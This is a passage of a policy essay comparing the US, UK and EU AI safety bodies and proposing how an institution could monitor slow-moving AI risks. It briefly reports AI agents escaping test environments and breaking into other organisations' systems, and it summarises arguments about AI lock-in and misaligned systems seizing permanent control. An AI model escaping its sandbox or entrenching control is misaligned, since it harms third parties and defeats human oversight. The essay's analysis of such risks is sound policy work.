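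The centre also had little influence on the government's main decisions about AI models that year. The administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people close to the president. No law requires officials or companies to listen to the centre.

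The centre has kept its ability to test models through these changes. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models and doing research as it had under Biden. Its technical staff are among the strongest in Washington and include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. A later administration could appoint a director and resume publication within weeks, but replacing the team would take years.

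The centre has little money to keep that team. Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so it can spend about $15 million this year. When the loan runs out, its spending will fall by a third unless Congress approves more money.

### The move towards the White House

In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that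 the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

Two former officials said in a November Associated Press story that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The government's explanation is plausible, because the centre had been too far from the people who make decisions. Supporters of the change argue it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings to suit the industry.

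A testing body can be close to political leaders and still be reliable. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, but the institute still publishes research. Since the US centre stopped publishing its assessments, outsiders have had no good way to tell whether the White House is using the centre's findings or changing them. An informal reporting line makes this harder to check, because it may leave no record of who gave which instruction.

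### The bill to put the centre into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has argued that it would be unhealthy for every new administration to start its own AI agency. Kratsios told him at a hearing that putting the centre into law was an important part of the administration's plans. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to 0.

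The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. The $20 million is about a quarter of the $84 million that Watney thinks a fully capable centre would need.

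The bill would give the centre only weak protection. Its text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), lets the commerce secretary appoint the director and doesn't protect the director from removal. *Trump v. Slaughter* left some room to protect officials below an agency's head, but the bill doesn't use it. The centre could hire at most 15 technical experts on special pay. It could publish its evaluations but would not have to, so the bill would not reverse the June decision.

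Other clauses would help the centre do its job. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, its goals and any staff shortages. The centre would also run research measuring AI systems' capabilities over time.

Slow-moving risks would get less attention because the bill emphasises national and economic security. It could still cover some effects on jobs, but probably not a gradual loss of skills or growing dependence on AI companions. Representative Valerie Foushee proposed an amendment to add assessments of AI's effects on child safety, then withdrew it.

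The law proposed in Obernolte's bill would also expire five years after it took effect, and the centre would then lose its legal basis unless Congress acted. The Commerce Department could presumably keep running the centre without the law, as it does now. An expiry date does make Congress reconsider a body in a fast-changing field, but the Montreal Protocol achieves this more safely, because its limits stay in force when governments review them and cannot agree on a change.

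Congress often fails to act on AI even when nobody objects. By mid-November, the AIP's tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on the bill after the committee's vote. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

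Someone would then have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026)), but the unanimous committee vote suggests that this change need not hurt the bill. Obernolte also has a Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, for the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). However, the centre also had support from both parties at the end of 2024, and Congress still did not pass a law.

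### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI summit. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

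The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so ministers could merge it, cut it or change its remit without a vote in Parliament. So far they have funded it generously, at about £66 million a year. The US centre has $10 million, which is about an eighth of the British budget according to ABC News. Transformer also counts the US centre's loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

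The British institute can't give companies orders either, but it has more influence than the US centre. According to Transformer, it contributes to the work of regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the US centre. The US centre may have reported its findings privately, but the lists at least show that developers take the British tests seriously.

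The institute also collects some of the data needed to track slow-moving risks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) included a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The institute would have to repeat the same questions for years to show a trend, and a minister who thought the subject had too little to do with security could stop the survey at any time.

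Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In November that year, Kyle said the legislation would also make the institute more independent of ministers. Two years later there was still no bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham is putting an international agreement first. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. This could lead senior ministers to consider the institute's findings, but the next prime minister could abolish the committee.

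The institute has outlasted Sunak's government and Keir Starmer's, which is encouraging in a country where ministers tend to close their predecessors' agencies. But neither prime minister was hostile to it. A statute would force ministers to argue in Parliament for closing the institute, though a determined majority could still close it. The statute could also give the institute a legal right to test models before companies release them.

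### The EU AI Office

The EU began with a law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. That year the Commission set up the AI Office, by a simple decision, as one of its own departments to help apply the Act. The Act gives the Office work that someone would have to do even if the Office closed.

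Only the Commission can propose repealing the Act. The European Parliament would then have to agree, along with at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single election could make that happen, so the Office has a firmer legal basis than either of the other two bodies.

It also has much stronger powers behind it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

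The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption protects such tests. If they are right, the Office could be unable to act on some of the most serious incidents so far, even if it keeps all its legal powers.

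The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them check advanced models. Others fund research or encourage businesses and public services to use AI. The Office therefore combines promotion with safety, a mix that failed at the US Atomic Energy Commission. It hired many of its technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, so it will have to work to keep their knowledge when they leave.

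The Office's head is a career official and so has protection from the kind of dismissal that Burns suffered. But politicians on the Commission make the final decisions on fines, and they also weigh other interests, such as trade. In November 2025 Lutnick, the minister responsible for the US centre, told the EU to relax its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. An investigation of two American companies could easily become part of such a negotiation.

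In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and credit, by up to 16 months. The proposal left the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models unchanged and would have given the AI Office more systems to supervise. Postponement can weaken even a law that is hard to repeal, and this delay would have fallen mainly on the rules for uses where harm is most likely to build up slowly.

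### The three bodies compared

| Feature | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive action; a bill has stalled in the House | Part of a ministry, with no statute | A Commission decision, supported by the AI Act |
| Money | Up to $10 million for 2026, plus a loan | About £66 million a year, which ministers control | Part of the EU's budget, which follows a seven-year plan |
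| Appointments | The White House removed one director after four days; no permanent head since his successor left | Ministers and senior officials choose the leaders | A career official in charge, with politicians deciding on fines |
| Staff | A small, expert team | More than three times as many as the US centre | More than 125 in 2025, with only some checking models |
| Allies | Members of both parties in Congress, and OpenAI | The prime minister's office, security agencies and regulators | The European Parliament and governments that supported the Act |

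The EU AI Office would be the hardest to abolish. The British institute is probably the best at finding dangers in new models, but it depends almost entirely on ministers' goodwill. The US centre is the weakest of the three on every feature except its allies and the quality of its staff, although most of the leading developers are American.

The next few years could be difficult for the American and British bodies. Neither is established by statute, and in Lewis's data bodies without one had about an even chance of lasting ten years. In 2028 both will reach the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found the risk of closure highest. The United States elects a president that November, and Britain must hold an election by August 2029.

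The US centre's allies also protect it less than they appear to. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and the science committee voted for it unanimously. This support did not prevent the removal of a director or the end of publication, because the administration did not need anyone's consent for either.

### Did informality help?

Defenders of the American and British approach can reply that neither body would exist if its government had waited for a law. Britain's taskforce became a working institute within months. The US institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, less than a year after it was founded. The EU took more than five years to get from its first proposal to enforcement powers, and AI changed a great deal in that time.

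Companies may also show more to a body that cannot punish them. Obernolte's bill would write this principle into law. If a company gave the centre information, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. INPO defends the secrecy of its grades on similar grounds but, unlike the US centre, it is backed by a regulator with legal powers.

Europe's experience suggests that companies will also cooperate with a body that can punish them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. They knew the law was coming and that signing would make it easier to show they were complying. Meta refused to sign despite the prospect of fines.

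Informality is a good way to start a safety body, but it becomes more of a liability as the body gains staff and knowledge worth protecting. Biden's officials set up the US institute without Congress, which meant Trump's officials could stop its publications without Congress too. A statute need not make the centre slower or more confrontational. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the House bill would let the centre do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

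Bullock also thinks politicians may not strengthen the centre until a frightening event makes them want to do it quickly. A good opportunity came in September 2026, after the reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control. Trump responded by asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, and the bill was still waiting for a vote.

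## How could an institution for slow-moving AI risks be designed?

If a frightening event moved politicians to act, they would probably build a body to prevent a repeat of it. A body for slow-moving risks has to start with measurement, but the tools are still crude. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) notes that no widely accepted metrics exist for the loss of human decision-making. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests some candidates, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

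### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of a country's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It should fall if companies and governments come to depend less on people's work. In the United States it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's index, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), shows a further fall of 0.7% in the third quarter.

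It is much less clear that AI is responsible. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) leaves out taxes such as tariffs, because neither workers nor owners receive that money. By this measure, labour's share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022 but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT and early 2026. The analysis stops just before the latest drops, so it can't explain them. But the economist Gregory Daco, quoted in Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026), also thinks the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom.

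Wages can rise even when labour's share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, point out that the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If automation cut the share from 60% to 55% but raised output from $100 an hour to $120, the wage would rise from $60 to $66. They estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. The result assumes competitive markets. If the share falls because dominant firms use their market power, wages should fall too.

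Disempowerment could continue while wages rose, because in that argument people are protected by others' need for their work. Autor and Kausik note that mineral-rich countries, where labour's share of income is typically low, tend to have poor records on democracy, although Norway is an exception. A monitoring body could therefore also track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, which is a closer measure of how much the government needs people's work.

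Workers' measured share of income depends heavily on how it is defined. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6% for the third quarter because it compares employees' compensation with the income of the whole economy. An official who could change the definition each year could report almost any trend.

### Decisions without human review

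AI companies have the best data on how often people let AI act without checking it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for problems. An indicator that counted only approvals would therefore have shown a loss of control that may not have happened.

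A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Both studies cover one company's product, and in the second a model classified each decision by who had made it. A public body would need the same data from several companies and a way to check the model's classifications.

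*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a simpler record, a list of what a company's AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including none. Such lists take little work to keep and are easy to compare from year to year, but they record only what the rules allow, so an action would still be listed as having human review even if the reviewer approved 300 recommendations an hour.

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that an inspector can detect careless review by planting recommendations that a careful reviewer should reject and counting how many are approved. A commenter on the post warned that planted errors mainly catch failures that inspectors already expect. The test would also miss a reviewer who notices a mistake but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

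To look for tipping points, Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many people are in the smallest decisive groups, meaning groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. If AI systems replace two members of a five-person committee that decides by majority, every majority still includes at least one person. If they replace a third, the AI systems can decide everything alone, although this change looks no bigger than the earlier ones. Counting seats would still miss another way Moon and Boudreaux describe that AI could come to control decisions, in which AI selects the options and people only choose among them.

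### Dependence on AI advice

Surveys of AI use are weak evidence of how much people depend on it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites American surveys from around the end of 2025 in which 18% of firms used AI and about 41% of workers used generative AI for their work. These figures don't distinguish workers who could easily manage without it from those who could not.

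*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "dependency ratio", which in effect divides how well the AI performs alone by how well a person and the AI perform together. If the AI scores 72 alone and the pair scores 80, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests that the person adds little. So far the ratio has been tried only in simulations. It also doesn't measure how well the person would do alone, which matters most if the AI becomes unavailable or starts giving bad advice.

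*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, examined 1.5 million chats with Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among chats that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users rated the worrying conversations more highly than average, so measured customer satisfaction could rise while the problem grew.

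The most convincing evidence would come from taking the AI away. Hospitals could test a sample of doctors without it every year, as in the study of tumour detection. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office, for example, could process one week's cases by hand and record how long it took and how many mistakes staff made. Such drills cost money and irritate the people who take part, but unlike the other indicators, they show directly whether people can still reverse the change.

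### A fixed purpose and changeable methods

Every indicator described so far will need revision within a few years. If the founding law listed them, the body would soon be measuring the wrong things. But if the body could change everything about itself, a hostile director could redefine its purpose. The usual solution is to make the purpose hard to change and the methods easy to change. The table shows how a legislature might do this.

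| What the rules cover | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether people are losing skills or influence to AI, and tell the public | The legislature, by two votes with an election between them |
| Powers and funding | The right to obtain usage data from large AI providers | The legislature, by an ordinary law |
| Indicators and warning levels | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | The body's board, after public notice and an outside review |
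| Test questions and software | This year's set of medical images | Staff, as long as they archive the old version |

In Britain, no parliament can bind the next, so the rule about two votes would work only as long as politicians respected it.

The boundary between purpose and methods is also easy to abuse. A board that wanted to hide a decline in labour's share could switch to a measure that left out tariffs and defend the change with a respectable economic argument. The law should therefore require the body to publish the old and new measures side by side for several years, as it would with a new test. This would expose the switch, though it doubles the cost of some surveys.

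### Planned adaptation

By the time a government knows enough about a technology to act, it may no longer be able to control it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces this problem back to the 1970s, and the evidence dilemma over AI is a version of it.

Planned adaptation is meant to ease this dilemma. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, use the term for programmes that revise their rules when new knowledge appears and also work to produce that knowledge. They surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation and found only five such programmes. The best known deal with air pollution, drugs and aircraft.

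US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air pollution standards every five years. In 1997 the agency set its first limits on fine particles, and industry disputed the studies behind them. Congress paid for a large research programme, and independent scientists reanalysed the most important studies and largely confirmed their findings. The agency then lowered the yearly limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. It has often missed the five-year deadline, and campaigners have had to sue to make it act.

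The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drug regulators learned from this case, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order companies to study a drug's safety after approval. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Department of Transportation has to reply within 90 days.

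An AI body would learn more slowly because influence is harder to measure than particles and heart attacks. It could still link its reviews to research in the same way, because a scheduled review with no new evidence only lets both sides repeat their arguments.

Companies dislike rules that keep changing. Morgan (2014) described a proposal to revise the rules for storing carbon dioxide underground every eight years, using evidence from projects around the world. An industry group was alarmed and asked for certainty. It accepted the idea after Morgan's team explained that new rules would exempt existing licences unless there was a major risk. For AI, the same compromise could protect a hospital that had bought an approved system from later rule changes. But the compromise would also leave old systems in use under rules that regulators knew to be inadequate, so the exception for major risks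 would have to include harms that build up slowly.

### Review clauses and sunset clauses

A review clause requires somebody to reconsider a rule by a certain date, and the rule stays in force if they do nothing. The review can become a formality. Under a sunset clause, the rule ends on that date unless somebody renews it. This guarantees that the rule gets attention, but a busy or divided legislature can end a programme that almost everyone wants to keep. America's programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 because one senator blocked a quick vote on an extension that the House had passed by 409 to 1.

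A small risk at each renewal adds up to a large one over decades. A body whose legal basis expires every five years needs five renewals to last 30 years. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all five pass is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Sunset clauses are better suited to emergency powers and restrictions, because people regain a freedom when these lapse and the legislature can restore the rule later. A two-year gap in staffing, records or data series can do permanent damage, so a review clause suits these better, ideally with an outside reviewer and a vote on the results.

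### One agency or several

A single agency could watch for slow harm, write rules and investigate failures. It would need only one set of scarce experts, who could share information freely, and the public would know whom to blame. But it would also have to investigate its own mistakes. For example, an agency that had approved an AI system for schools would be slow to find that the system was harming pupils' ability to write.

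Aviation shows the value of separating investigators from regulators. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which certified the aircraft. The board began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. The board cannot change rules itself, which makes it less of a target for companies but lets regulators reject its advice.

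In the United States, separation might also let the monitor's leaders keep their protection against removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*. But three small bodies are easier to cut than one large one, may compete for the same engineers, and can each assume that another is dealing with a problem.

A large country could afford a separate monitor, regulator and investigator. A smaller one might keep regulation in its existing ministries and combine monitoring and investigation, since both depend on good records and neither requires the power to approve anything. In either case, the law should give the monitor and the investigator the right to see the regulator's files.

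### Longtermist reforms

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose broader changes: research institutes and archivists inside government, assessments of how new laws would affect future generations, citizens' assemblies tasked with representing future people, and eventually a legislative chamber devoted to them. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, mainly because so many people may live in it.

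Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* sorts the causes of political short-termism into three groups, which help in judging these ideas. Politicians may not know a policy's long-term effects, may not care about them, or may face elections and budgets that discourage them from acting. Research institutes address only the lack of knowledge, while a new chamber would change the incentives. Founders Pledge is uncertain how much each cause contributes and how much reform would change policy.

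For slow-moving AI risks, the research institutes and archivists are the most useful and the easiest to defend. Posterity assessments could turn into paperwork. America's environmental impact statements, which are similar, took four and a half years on average in the 2010s. Nobody can confidently forecast a law's effect on AI dependence in 2080, either. The democratic objection to unelected vetoes applies most strongly to a new chamber.

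Citizens' assemblies could decide which changes count as losses, which experts can't do alone. Researchers can measure how many teenagers ask an AI system for advice before asking a friend, but they have no special authority to say how many is too many. An assembly of randomly chosen citizens could hear the evidence and recommend a warning level. Its conclusions would depend heavily on who briefed it, so a body whose budget depends on the answer should not choose the speakers.

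### Approval before release

Some people want governments to license advanced AI the way the FDA licenses drugs. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under approval regulation, a company must run required experiments and convince an agency with the results before it may sell its product. The agency therefore does not have to prove harm after millions of people have started using the product.

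Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version of drug approval would suit advanced AI. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, but an AI model changes with each update, and other companies build their own products on it. Drug trials test for known kinds of harm, and nobody has a complete list of the harms AI might cause. AI systems can also harm people who never chose to use them, while many of a drug's risks fall on the patient who takes it. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could reduce some of these problems.

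No trial before release could reveal slow risks, because they come from years of use by millions of people. An agency might correctly approve fifty AI tutors, one at a time, and never consider what happens when most children learn from an AI tutor. Requiring approval could also favour large companies that can afford the tests.

A narrower version may work better. A regulator could attach conditions when it approves AI for specific high-stakes uses. For example, it could license a hospital to use AI to read medical scans on condition that the hospital tests its doctors without AI every year and publishes the results. These tests would provide the data that the monitor needs.

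### The case against permanence

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". He calculated that a generation lasted about 19 years and argued that every law should expire after that time. Madison replied that regular expiry would create dangerous gaps in government and make property insecure. He added that the living inherit improvements from the dead and so owe them something in return.

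Madison has the better argument about continuity, but Jefferson's worry applies especially to AI safety, because people in 2026 know very little about how a society with advanced AI would work. Some of the changes they fear may turn out to be harmless, like no longer doing long division by hand. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar point about navigating by the stars, a skill that people can lose to satellite navigation without losing control of their lives. An institution that treated every lost skill as a harm could delay treatments and discoveries that people would value much more than those skills.

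A monitoring body also has an interest in finding danger, because its budget depends on doing so. Its founders could ask it to state in advance what results would count as good news, and require it to shrink or drop a subject after, say, ten years of such results. That would reduce its insulation somewhat. Years without incidents should not be enough on their own to trigger the cut.

### How AI could make an institution's goals permanent

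No institution has yet been able to keep its goals completely fixed, because officials die, disagree and reinterpret their instructions. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove these limits and preserve an institution's goals for millions of years. The paper defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain possible. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

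1. **Preserving the goals.** A written constitution leaves gaps that later readers fill in their own way. An institution could instead store an entire AI mind and ask it how the original goals apply to a new situation. Error-correcting codes would keep each copy exact, and copies in many places would survive a local disaster.
2. **Finding loyal staff.** Human employees want things for themselves, such as money, status or survival. Developers might be able to build AI systems that want only what the institution wants, and could test them in thousands of simulated crises. Nobody can do this reliably today, but Finnveden and his colleagues suspect that it is possible with enough time and effort.
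3. **Preventing drift.** AI systems that keep learning might gradually change their values. The institution could consult a fresh copy of the original before big decisions, reset its workers often, or let many copies vote. If each of five copies erred 10% of the time, independently, a majority would err less than 1% of the time. Copies with the same flaw would all make the same mistake, however, and voting would not help. A very cautious institution could also ban whatever lines of thought might change its values, including much of philosophy.
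4. **Resisting outsiders.** An institution with uncontested military and economic power could watch everyone else closely enough to stop any rival from arming. It could spread its equipment across the Earth and later to other planets, so that no natural disaster would destroy it.

The last step is the most demanding, because the great powers would have to create such an institution together or lose to whoever did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in would be feasible, and say that almost nobody may want it. They add that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive. They also think misaligned systems could take control permanently if the second step fails and people build increasingly powerful AI anyway.

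Most of this is far beyond what a safety agency with 200 employees could do. But a body that polices dangerous AI would have a respectable reason to want many of the same things, including wide surveillance, AI staff that never leak or resign, and the power to stop others from building rival systems. The better it became at preserving its founders' aims, the harder it would be to correct their mistakes.

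The founders should therefore limit what the body can entrench. It could protect people's ability to notice and reverse changes without defending any particular economy, culture or set of beliefs. Courts and elected politicians, not the body's own AI systems, should make the final decision on what its mandate means. Its powers to restrict or monitor people should expire unless legislators renew them, and it should not control enough computing power or weapons to refuse an order to close. These limits have a serious drawback, because they make the body easier for a bad government to destroy. But a society can rebuild an agency that has been closed, while it might never get rid of one that had locked in the wrong goals.

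### AI as staff and as memory

A safety body will use AI long before any of this becomes possible, and it should. A new official could use a model to search forty years of files in an afternoon and find out why the board chose a particular warning level in 2031. The body could also use models to repeat old analyses with little effort and check thousands of company reports for inconsistencies.

However, an AI system on the staff could draw only on what people had recorded, and even perfect notes would not have explained how to make Fogbank. AI staff could also speed up the loss of skill that the body exists to detect, because junior officials learn to judge evidence by doing the work that a model would take over. Anthropic's study of coding sessions suggests that the officials' judgement would still matter. Of the sessions where users seemed to be novices in the subject, 15% ended in verified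 success, compared with 28% to 33% where users seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge.

If the best AI models come from the companies the institution examines, relying on them would let those companies learn what it is looking for, raise the price or withdraw a model its procedures depend on. The institution could reduce this risk by using models from at least two suppliers, running some of them on its own computers and keeping frozen copies. It should also plant errors in its own AI's reports to check that its officials still catch them.

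### Thirty years of a hypothetical body

Suppose a medium-sized parliamentary democracy sets up an AI monitoring office by statute in 2028. The office has 150 staff and $60 million a year, half from an annual vote and half from an inflation-linked levy on large AI providers. It must publish its main indicators every March, and a national library and a foreign archive hold copies of its records. All the figures and events below are invented.

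Suppose that in 2032 a new government cancels the $30 million that depends on the annual vote and appoints a director who thinks the office is a waste of money. The levy still pays for the core surveys, and the fixed publication date makes it hard to hide bad results. The same protections give parliament less power to discipline the office if it goes wrong. Nothing protects the office from a majority willing to repeal the statute, or from a director who publishes the numbers but avoids awkward questions about them.

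The next government restores the money, and the decade from 2034 to 2044 is quiet. The levy keeps its value because it is linked to inflation. Had it been fixed in cash, 3% annual inflation would have reduced its value by 26% over the ten years without anyone voting for a cut. The office also tests diagnostic software for hospitals and supplies data to insurers, and both would complain if it closed. These services take up a fifth of its staff's time and draw its attention towards problems that hospitals and insurers want solved. Ministers also remain free to ignore the office's reports, even ten accurate ones in a row.

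In 2046 AI companies begin hiring the office's technical staff at three times their salaries, and 30% leave each year. The office depends on 20 specialised skills. If only one person had each skill, it would lose an average of six skills a year. It has always trained two people in each, which reduces the average loss to 1.8 (20 × 0.3²), and training a third person in each would reduce it to about 0.5. Training two people is expensive because the office pays many of its staff to learn jobs that somebody already does. This protection also fails if a company hires a whole team at once, because the departures are then no longer independent.

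In 2050 one of the main indicators, the share of important decisions that people review, stops being reliable. Official figures put it at 98%, but only because companies have an employee click "approve" on everything. The office plants errors and finds that reviewers catch only one in five. Its rules let the board adopt the catch rate as the new indicator without a new law, and the office publishes both indicators for three years. The extra testing costs money and annoys the reviewers. The office cannot reconstruct the catch rate for 2028, and it may be missing other harms that nobody has thought to measure.

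In 2055 a diplomatic crisis leads a foreign government to forbid its AI companies to answer the office's requests. Those companies supply two-thirds of the AI systems used in the office's country. The office can continue most of its data series because it tests the country's doctors, officials and pupils, whichever models they use. It has always paid for its own surveys, although buying the companies' data would have been cheaper. But it can no longer examine the foreign models, so it may see people's behaviour change without being able to find out why.

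If each of these five protections independently had an 85% chance of holding for thirty years, the chance that all five held would be 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The founders should expect at least one to fail in that time, and plan for somebody to rebuild the office afterwards. A successor could hire new staff and get a new law passed within a few years, but it couldn't go back and measure how well doctors worked without AI in 2028. The founders should therefore start taking those measurements and storing copies elsewhere before they settle the rest of the design.
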